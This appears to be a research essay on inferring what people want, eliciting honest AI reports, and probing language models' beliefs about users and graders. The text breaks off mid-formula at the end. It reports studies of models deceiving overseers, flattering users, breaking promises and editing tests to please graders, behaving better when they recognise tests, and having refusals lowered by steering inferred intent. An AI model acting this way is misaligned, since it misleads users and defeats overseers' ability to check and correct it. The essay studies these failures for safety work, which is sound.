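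*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which describes what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all their skills and biases. An observer sees only the actions, which are compatible with any reward function because there is always a planner that would produce the same actions from it.

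Suppose an office worker always chooses a morning meeting over an afternoon one.

| Explanation | Value of morning | Value of afternoon | How the worker chooses | What an agent should book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Morning |
| Perverse | 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option | Afternoon |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes mornings regardless of value | Either |

All three explanations predict every choice correctly, so more observations can't separate them. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Complaints don't help either, because they are also behaviour, which all three explanations can account for. If the agent books an afternoon and the worker objects, the worker may be perverse and objecting to what they want.

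The Boltzmann formula has the same problem, because different combinations of β and values can predict the same choices. A worker with β = 1 who values mornings more by 1 chooses them 73 percent of the time, and so does a worker with β = −1 who values afternoons more by 1. Assuming the wrong β preserves the order of the inferred values only if the sign is right.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the rational worker into the perverse one takes two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function, so the two programs are almost equally long. The habit explanation is close to the shortest possible, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one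 contains hardly anything else.

They also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate this influence from their real tastes for each product.

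This part of the argument is a conjecture. Critics reply that the reasonable explanation might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, and that similar reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't remove the problem of the two minus signs. A physicist can also tolerate two theories that make identical predictions, whereas an office agent has to book either the morning or the afternoon.

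If a learner assumes nothing about how a person plans, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation can't supply. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they presumably share such assumptions already.

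One obvious assumption is that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. This assumption rules out a worker who is always perverse, but not one who is sensible about meetings and perverse about spending, or one who acts out of habit.

### Learning biases from modest assumptions

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few weak assumptions are enough. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student cares too much about the short term might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

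Shah and colleagues therefore learn the person's planner from data. They assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person's goals are known for some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

In the first case, the researchers train a neural network on tasks with known rewards to predict what the person does. They then freeze the network and search for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in new tasks. In the second case, they first train the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjust the network and the estimated rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

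The tests of both methods used twelve simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One person was rational, and five each had a different bias: short-sightedness, overconfidence, underconfidence, or one of two kinds of temptation by nearby rewards. The other six were versions of these that also made random mistakes. The table shows the share of the possible reward that an ideal planner would collect using the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve people. The last column shows how often each learner correctly predicted the rational person's next move after the walls had changed.

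| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% | 61% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 60% |
| Rewards known for some tasks | 90% | 62% |
| The person is close to rational | 86% | 64% |
| Only that the person plans consistently | 3% | 72% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The learner that assumed least was the best at predicting what the person would do, but it was the worst of the five at working out what the person wanted, and almost useless at it. An assessor who compared only the learners' predictions would have picked it.

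The two learners with an extra assumption did better than those that assumed a fixed kind of rationality, which supports the reply that modest assumptions can be enough. But the neural network planned poorly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation of rational behaviour, the share of reward recovered for the rational person rose from about 87 to 98 percent. The exact calculation also recovered at least 87 percent for biased people who made no random mistakes, but as little as 9 percent for some biased people who made them. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers should combine learning with what they know about human biases. Better networks could reduce the loss from poor planning, but they would still need the extra assumptions.

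These assumptions are also harder to justify for real people than for simulated ones. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. An office agent could learn what mistakes its user makes from tasks with a stated goal, such as finding the cheapest flight that arrives before noon. If the user often overlooks baggage fees, the agent can allow for this when it interprets other bookings, but it can't assume that the user makes similar mistakes when deciding whom to trust with a contract.

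When a person does have a known bias, their behaviour can reveal preferences that rational behaviour would hide. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

### Truth or the evaluator's verdict

Designers could avoid inferring people's wants from their behaviour by asking them to judge facts. An evaluator marks the system's answers to factual questions right or wrong. This creates a similar ambiguity, because the system might learn either to give true answers or to give the answers the evaluator would mark as right.

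The two differ when the system knows something the evaluator doesn't. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the resulting problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalize the problem mathematically and prove two theorems about it.

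In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, two policies fit the labels perfectly. One reports whether the code is correct, and the other reports whether the engineer would think it is correct. They differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers most need the system's help.

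Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee who makes a wrong decision because he trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. For a sufficiently capable system whose observations determine the right answer, truthful and honest answers are the same, so rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. But developers can reward only the answers that an evaluator believes to be true.

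Their first theorem is that if an evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, every *robustly capable* system is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system sees, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. A system is robustly capable if it finds the best policy however the conditions change. In the proof, the system earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to predict the verdict.

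Only some errors are learnable in this sense. Suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of flaw 40 percent of the time. A system that sees the flaw earns an average reward of 0.6 for reporting it and 0.4 for calling the code correct, so reporting it is still the better choice. If the engineer misses the flaw 80 percent of the time, reporting it earns 0.2 and calling the code correct earns 0.8. Random slips by a generally reliable evaluator are therefore much less dangerous than a blind spot.

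The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Rewarding true answers and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then favour the same policies throughout training. If the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that do equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. Perfect feedback can't exclude this, because the simulator and a truthful system differ only on cases the feedback never covers.

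### What the theorems assume

The second theorem proves that training may produce a simulator, so "impossibility" here means that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest system. The theorem does not prove that a simulator is likely. The result depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either an honest system or a simulator. The theorem would not apply to developers with good reason to think that their method favours honest systems.

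The first theorem makes a stronger claim and needs more assumptions. It covers systems that make a single decision, and it assumes that the best decision depends on the facts and that the system's answer affects only its reward. It doesn't directly apply to an office agent, whose reports change what its user does next. No real system is optimal under every possible change of conditions either, though a less capable system can still learn an evaluator's more obvious blind spots.

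Both theorems also assume that the system and its developers describe the world using the same variables. If a system represents code using concepts that no engineer has, it may be unclear what an honest answer to an engineer's question would be. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside, so their version of the problem is easier than the real one.

### When a better overseer model makes a system less honest

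Suppose an engineer labels 95 percent of programs correctly but labels the other 5 percent safe because they contain a kind of vulnerability the engineer always misses. A system that can recognise the vulnerability but doesn't know about this blind spot reports every case it finds and earns 95 percent of the possible reward. Once it discovers the blind spot, it can earn 100 percent by calling those programs safe. The system has become dangerous only because its model of the overseer improved.

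Lang and Forré's method treats ratings only as evidence of what the rater wants, so it can use a model of the rater to correct them. If training instead rewards the rating itself, the system can use the same model to identify which failures it can leave out of its report without lowering its rating.

More data and greater capability correct one kind of error in an overseer model by improving its predictions of what overseers will approve. A safety argument that relies on the accuracy of those predictions must also establish what training rewards. If training rewards the evaluators' verdict, a system's unusually accurate predictions of its evaluators are a reason for concern.

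### Possible ways round

Economists' methods for getting people to reveal what they know don't solve the problem. The scoring rules used for weather forecasts can reward honest probabilities only after the weather is known. In some auctions, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the winner gets the object and has to pay. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers need a system that stays honest when nobody can check its answer and the answer has no consequences for the system.

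The second theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so one way around it is to give feedback on the system's internal activity as well as its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that a language model's internal activity can predict whether its statement is true even when the text is misleading. However, a system that simulates its evaluator may represent both the truth and the evaluator's opinion, and a detector trained only on cases where these agree could learn to detect either one.

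Training might also favour honesty by default. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and always reporting the truth may be simpler than reporting it only when a particular engineer would notice a falsehood. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some, but not all, of its mistakes. However, some bad rules are simple too, such as "agree with the user", which is much shorter than a list of true facts.

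Another approach gives the evaluator information that an ordinary reviewer lacks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a model to adopt an honest second persona. An external model helps create the training data. It sees both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and knows which set produced each response. A reviewer who saw only the response couldn't have produced the same data, so the model can't fit the data by simulating such a reviewer. This sets a higher standard for the model, but it could still learn to simulate the better-informed evaluator.

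Harris and colleagues instead tell the model, in each training example, how reliable its evaluator's feedback is. When the model is in use, they tell it that its evaluator is strict. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It earned a reward of 1 for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for wrongly accepting it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was supposed to be. After training, the researchers gave the model a description of an evaluator who gave no credit for agreement.

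| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct descriptions clearly helped on average, but three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree. The test was also fairly easy. For evaluators in the lower half of the suggestibility range, rejecting a wrong answer already earned a higher reward than accepting it, so the model had examples of honesty being rewarded. The researchers also knew exactly how suggestible each evaluator was, whereas developers can't accurately describe an evaluator whose blind spots nobody has discovered.

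In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. The share of even-handed responses was 64.8 percent with the labels and 49.8 percent without them. It was 82 percent before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

### Wrong beliefs that experience does not correct

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that a system that keeps learning while in use may still never discover its mistakes if its model is too simple to represent the truth. The system's beliefs determine its actions, and its actions determine which evidence it gets, so a wrong belief can produce evidence that seems to confirm it.

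In the main example, an assistant can either agree with a user's mistaken opinion or correct it. Suppose users approve 60 percent of the answers that agree with them and 90 percent of the honest corrections. An assistant that could learn these two rates separately would choose honesty. But this one assumes that users approve agreement with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent users who usually approve both.

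With the same users, an assistant can settle into either always agreeing or being honest, depending on how it starts. One that starts by always agreeing sees 60 percent approval, learns θ = 0.6 and concludes that honesty would get only 40 percent, so it keeps agreeing. One that starts out honest sees 90 percent approval, learns θ = 0.1 and stays honest.

Occasional honesty doesn't necessarily break the pattern. If the assistant agrees in a share *a* of its answers, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

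θ = 0.6a + 0.1(1 − a)

With *a* = 0.9, θ is 0.55, so the assistant still expects more approval for agreement than for honesty. Users approved 90 percent of the honest answers in its data, but its model has to fit all the data with one number, and most of the data comes from answers that agreed with the user. θ falls below 0.5, and the assistant expects more approval for honesty, only if more than 20 percent of its answers are honest.

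Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting behaviour for such an assistant if users approve honest answers more than half the time and agreement less than half the time. If users approve both less than half the time, the assistant keeps switching between them, even when honesty is approved more often, because each behaviour earns less approval than the assistant predicted and makes the other look better.

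The second example concerns the overseer's attention. An agent receives a reward of 10 for being honest, 100 for a deception that succeeds and −100 for one that the overseer catches. Deception has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. If the agent's model can't represent a chance above 10 percent, the agent always expects a reward of at least 80 from deception. Even if it is caught every time, it raises its estimate only to 10 percent, the highest value its model allows, and keeps deceiving the overseer.

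Xu and colleagues tested both examples by having language models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, make repeated choices while seeing the results of their last ten choices. The models' behaviour broadly matched the theory. They were reliably honest when users rewarded honesty but not agreement, varied widely when users rewarded both, and switched most often when users rewarded neither.

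The experiments don't establish that language models have the one-number model of approval. A model that had agreed ten times in a row had no recent evidence about honesty, so it might have kept agreeing even if it could represent the two approval rates separately. In the deception test, the researchers used the prompt to set the models' beliefs about the risk of detection. Models prompted to be overconfident kept deceiving even when detection was almost certain. This shows that instructions can override evidence, but it doesn't show that training produces such beliefs.

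Xu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can believe so that no experience can justify unsafe behaviour. An agent that can't believe its chance of being caught is below 90 percent stays honest even when nobody is watching. In that case its model of the overseer is badly wrong, and the safety argument depends on the error persisting. The designers would have to make sure that nothing the agent later learns about how closely people check its work can lower its estimate below 90 percent.

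## What language models infer about their users and graders

Designers who want to preserve an agent's belief about its overseers first have to find that belief inside the system. In a language model, the belief is part of a learned model of its overseers and consists of patterns of numbers. Researchers can now read and change some of these patterns, and their experiments show that refusals, flattery and even honesty partly depend on them. In this research, "belief" is shorthand for an internal state that predicts what a model answers and does.

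### Reading and changing a user model

A language model processes text in layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns this list into a score:

score = w·h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activity, and b is a constant. Researchers choose both so that, for instance, a score above zero means the model represents the user as wealthy. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which average (2, 5) in conversations with poorer users and (6, 5) with wealthier ones. Only the first average differs, so w = (1, 0) and b = −4 would separate the two groups.

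Steering adds a direction v to the activity while the model is running:

h_new = h + αv

Steering with v = (−4, 0) and α = 1 changes the model's activity from what is typical for a wealthier user to what is typical for a poorer one. If the model then recommends cheaper hotels in response to the same words, the direction can influence its behaviour.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues built both techniques into a dashboard for chatbot users. The dashboard shows the chatbot's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change them (described in Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*). It helped participants notice biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. It also let users correct errors in the chatbot's model of them, which they are best placed to spot.

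Much of this early work, including the dashboard, relied on artificial cues about the user, such as the sentence "I don't have much money." *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes trained on such cues work on ordinary conversations. It used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts with similar cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing scores about 0.34. An assessor who checked such a probe only on artificial cues would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on natural conversations.

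### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues first measure what the model infers about the user. They give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about thirteen attributes of the user, including gender, income, emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user's intentions are benign or adversarial. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities the model assigns to each answer.

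The method then uses two copies of the model, neither of which changes during training. The "teacher" reads the conversation. The "student" sees only a question about the user, so it has nothing to base an answer on except what arrives through a narrow channel:

v = A·h_teacher

h_new = h_student + B·v

Training adjusts only A, which compresses 4,096 numbers from the teacher's activity into 128, and B, which writes those 128 numbers into the student's activity. The goal is to bring the student's answers as close as possible to those the model gives after reading the conversation. Because the student learns about the user only through the 128 numbers, they should contain what the model needs to answer the questions.

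The researchers trained this channel for three small open models on about 58,000 real chats and adversarial prompts. They then tested whether probes could recover each model's beliefs from the 128 numbers, and whether steering could change its answers about the user.

| Model | Macro-F1, 128 numbers | Macro-F1, full activity | Answers changed, 128 numbers | Answers changed, full activity | Answers changed, random direction |
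|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Compression loses little of what a probe can read, but even from the full activity, probes predicted the model's most likely answer only about 80 percent of the time. Steering through the 128 numbers worked much better than ordinary steering in Llama, but the advantage was smaller in the other two models.

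Steering was also imprecise. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama, its answers about the other twelve changed 37 percent of the time on average. An experimenter who lowers the model's estimate of a user's income may therefore also change its estimate of the user's education.

The 128 numbers also show the models' default user, who is on average a middle-income European man with no political leanings, a neutral mood and benign intentions. The models are confident only about the intentions, and the default probably reflects the conversations in the data. Still, it may not fit the users of a developer who mostly serves, say, African students.

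### How inferred intent changes a refusal

Refusing harmful requests is one of the main safeguards in a language model. Holmov and colleagues found that Llama's refusals depend on what the model infers about the person asking as well as on the request. On 390 prompts, a probe for the user's intent predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether the model would refuse.

Steering the inferred intent from adversarial to benign, while leaving the harmful requests unchanged, lowered the refusal rate from 98 to 62 percent. Steering the user's inferred gender lowered it only to 87 percent, as did random changes of the same size. About 11 points of the drop therefore probably come from disturbing the model at all, and about 25 from changing the intent it infers.

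The experiment may have changed more than the intent the model attributes to users. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The model seems to place users on a single scale from hostile to well-meaning, and the experiment can't separate the four attributes.

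Ordinary users can't steer a model because they don't have access to its internal activity, but the model can misjudge them without steering. It might take a security engineer who writes curt messages about malware to be hostile, or a polite fraudster to be harmless. Even after steering, the model refused most of the requests, so the content of a request matters too. A safety argument that cites a refusal rate would still have to state what kinds of users the model inferred from the test prompts.

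These models are far smaller than frontier models. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ziqian Zhong and others, which found that frontier models also change their behaviour depending on who they infer the user is, and rarely mention it.

### What models assume users want

A model can also flatter users because it misjudges what they want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) investigated whether sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear, comes from wrong assumptions about what users are looking for. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* begins by asking models to state their assumptions.

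When someone asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o put the probability at 30 percent that the user suspected they were in the wrong and wanted reassurance. This was typical, as "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of people asking for personal advice. The phrase appeared in 28 percent of GPT-4o's outputs and 27 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's for posts by people who had behaved badly and were asking a forum to judge them.

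The researchers then had models score each prompt from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as "the user is seeking validation" and "the user is right." They trained probes to predict these scores from the internal activity of two Llama models. The probes explained 64 percent of the variation in scores for the larger model and 50 percent for the smaller one. They did best at predicting the score for whether the user wanted emotional support.

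Steering the models against assumptions of this kind made them validate users less and answer more directly. It reduced a standard measure of answer quality by at most about 10 percent, whereas steering directly against sycophancy reduced it by more than half in the worst case. This supports the explanation that the assumptions contribute to sycophancy, since changing them had a similar effect on it with less damage to answer quality.

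The method had much less effect on other kinds of sycophancy. Its effect was small on whether models accepted a flawed premise, and weak and inconsistent on whether they agreed with factual errors. Steering models to assume that the user wanted objectivity made them hedge more rather than less.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest that models make these wrong assumptions because they learn from conversations between people, who may want different things from a machine. For posts from the forum, 68 percent of survey answers indicated that the poster wanted emotional support or reassurance from other people. When participants imagined putting the same questions to an AI, the figure was 54 percent. For questions designed to hint at a wish for reassurance, the figure was 94 percent with other people and 58 percent with an AI.

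Part of this gap could come from a difference in perspective, because one group judged what somebody else was seeking while the other imagined what they themselves would expect. A second survey avoided this problem by describing the same texts either as messages or as messages to an AI, and it also found that people expected more information and practical help from AI. Even so, more than half the answers about AI in the first survey favoured emotional support. A model that assumes users want reassurance is therefore often right, which makes it harder to correct than one that is always wrong.

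A wrong assumption can also grow during a conversation. Cheng and colleagues had models assess eight very long chat transcripts from six people who suffered serious psychological harm during "delusional spirals" with chatbots. GPT-4o's and Gemini's estimates of how much the users wanted support, company and agreement rose as the conversations went on. Llama's estimates fell, possibly because it handles long texts poorly. A short test at the start of a conversation would not detect this change.

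### Whether sycophancy has one cause or several

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two kinds of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim but gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. If all sycophancy had the same internal cause, developers could watch for it with one probe.

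They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on both. The table gives the probability that a probe scores a random sycophantic answer higher than a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Factual probe on factual cases | Factual probe on opinions | Opinion probe on opinions | Opinion probe on factual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
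| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent both kinds of sycophancy in much the same way, since the steering directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama the similarity was −0.11, so the two kinds have little in common there. Steering against each kind separately in Llama reduced opinion sycophancy to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for a single combined direction. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that unnoticed differences between their two sets of conversations could have affected the results. But a developer can't assume that a probe that detects both kinds of sycophancy in one model will detect both in another.

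Some sycophancy may hardly involve a model of the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models exam questions along with a user's wrong answer. On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time. The rate differed by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be professors. In the models they examined internally, the activity for different levels of claimed expertise largely overlapped. A model that weighed the user's knowledge would have deferred more to the professor, so these models seem to have reacted to the stated opinion itself. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that changing assumptions about the user does little to stop agreement with factual errors.

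### Aiming at the grader's judgement

A language model's overseers include its users and, during reinforcement learning, a grader, often automated, that scores its outputs. A reward-seeking model aims for the grader's approval instead of the behaviour its developers intended. It behaves identically to a model that does what its developers want as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, like the two policies that fit an engineer's labels equally well.

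Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards a certain feature in code, such as double quotation marks, and users who prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often the feature appears:

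gap = R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

R is the share of solutions with the feature. If double quotation marks appear in 80 percent of the first copy's solutions and 30 percent of the second's, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The opposing preference is essential because models in early trials, where the documents described only one party's preference, inferred that the others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange preference in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

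Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the method's results are uncertain when a model's preference is weak.

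They then applied it to four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps between the other three changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some of the other task sets.

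Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the job and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
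|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended far more than the early model's on what it believed about the grader. An assessor who saw only the 9 percent figure would conclude that the late model was more honest, and a safety argument based on that figure would fail if the model's belief changed. The two models differed in a similar way in a second test, which tempted them to falsify regulatory reports.

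Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks, which they learned to pass by editing the tests. On a measure of coding style unrelated to the cheating, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

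The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Flaws in the documents can't easily explain the gap's growth between stages, because every stage used the same ones. The method is better at revealing reward-seeking than at ruling it out, because a gap of zero could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the documents.

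Teaching a model not to game its graders may not prevent it from learning to do so later. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller OpenAI model to follow written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. They then trained it in coding environments where cheating was rewarded. The model still learned to cheat, even when they continued to reward it for following the rules in other tasks.

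### When a model believes it is being tested

A test of a model's behaviour is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that believes it is being tested may behave as it thinks the testers want, and in that case good results don't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of cases that it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of tests. The test will then show a failure rate of

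(1 − r)·p

If a model fails in 10 percent of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, but recognises 80 percent of runs and never fails in those, the measured failure rate is 2 percent. Recognition can also weaken the evidence from a test without any failures. Normally, 1,000 runs without a failure would let an assessor say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the model recognised 900 of them as tests, then in the worst case only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3 percent. The recognised runs may still count, because a model can recognise a test and behave as it normally would. But the assessor usually doesn't know what share of the runs the model recognised.

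The problem was already affecting published results in 2025. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many alignment tests as tests and then generally behaved "unusually well" (quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*). Anthropic withheld the full results of Claude Haiku 4.5's tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in real situations (Willison, 2025).

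How often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to how often it recognises one. In tests for research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases without reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. A preview version of the newer Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 and 17.1 percent of cases. Yet when testers asked the models directly, the Opus 4.5 preview was slightly better at distinguishing these tests from real use.

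Evaluators therefore also look at internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, in about 5 percent of sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if researchers can measure how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

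OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes this from "oversight gaming," in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test's meaning. OpenAI says metagaming is not harmful in itself but may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning. The card describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

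The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra may recognise tests more often than Sol but mention them less, because it solves harder tasks with much less written reasoning. This is an inference from Astra's abilities, not a direct measurement of its awareness. The concern is still reasonable given what OpenAI found about Astra's reasoning, and fewer remarks about suspected tests could not rule it out.

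### The limits of probes and self-reports

A probe can be accurate by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. If frustrated users in the training data tend to write short messages, a probe for frustration may partly measure message length. Bajwa and Poesio describe earlier truth probes that failed on simple changes such as negation, which suggests that they had learned a correlate of truth in their training data.

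Steering provides stronger evidence, but the direction that best detects a property may not be the one that changes behaviour most. Bajwa and Poesio compared two ways of finding a direction in Llama-3.1-8B. One fits a boundary between examples with and without a property, and the other subtracts the average activity of one group from that of the other. For deception and high-stakes situations, the boundary method was better at detection and the averaging method was better at steering. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. A developer who has shown that a probe detects sycophancy therefore has to test separately whether steering along the probe's direction helps.

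Successful steering also doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Cheng and colleagues caution that something unidentified might cause both the stated assumptions and the flattery, or that their probes might detect features of language that correlate with the assumptions rather than the assumptions themselves.

Self-reports depend on how researchers ask for them. In Holmov and colleagues' study, a model's answers to differently worded and ordered versions of the same question matched its most common answer only 72 to 78 percent of the time on average, though answers about the user's intent matched 92 to 95 percent of the time. Asking can also change the behaviour under study. Cheng and colleagues found that making a model state its assumptions before replying could make the reply more sycophantic.

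Both methods also find only what researchers look for. Holmov and colleagues' thirteen attributes cover who the user is, how they feel and what they intend. None covers what the user believes the model has done or whether the user is reading its output. The model's beliefs about these two things are the ones that matter when an office agent reports a cancelled subscription or asks for approval. Even a perfect probe for attention would show only that the agent believes its user is attentive, and that belief could be wrong.

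## Testing a guarantee with changed overseers

To find out whether an agent's beliefs about its user are true, an assessor has to compare them with what real users do. Users will also change as they leave, get tired, or start to trust the agent. An assessor can test directly whether a guarantee still holds after such changes by changing the overseer, leaving the agent as it is, and counting the harmful actions that get through.

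### The office agent in numbers

Suppose the office agent takes 10,000 actions, and its user would object to 100 of them (these figures are invented). The agent recognises 95 percent of the objectionable actions and asks before taking them, and the user stops 90 percent of those. The agent then takes five objectionable actions without asking, and the user fails to stop another 9.5, for a total of 14.5.

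Now a new user with different preferences takes over, and the agent recognises only 80 percent of the actions this person would object to. Out of 100 such actions, the agent takes 20 without asking, and the user approves 8 of the 80 sent for review, so 28 go ahead. The new user reviews as carefully as the old one, so the whole increase comes from the agent's less accurate model of its user.

If r is the share of objectionable actions the agent asks about, and s is the share of those that the user stops, the number that get through is

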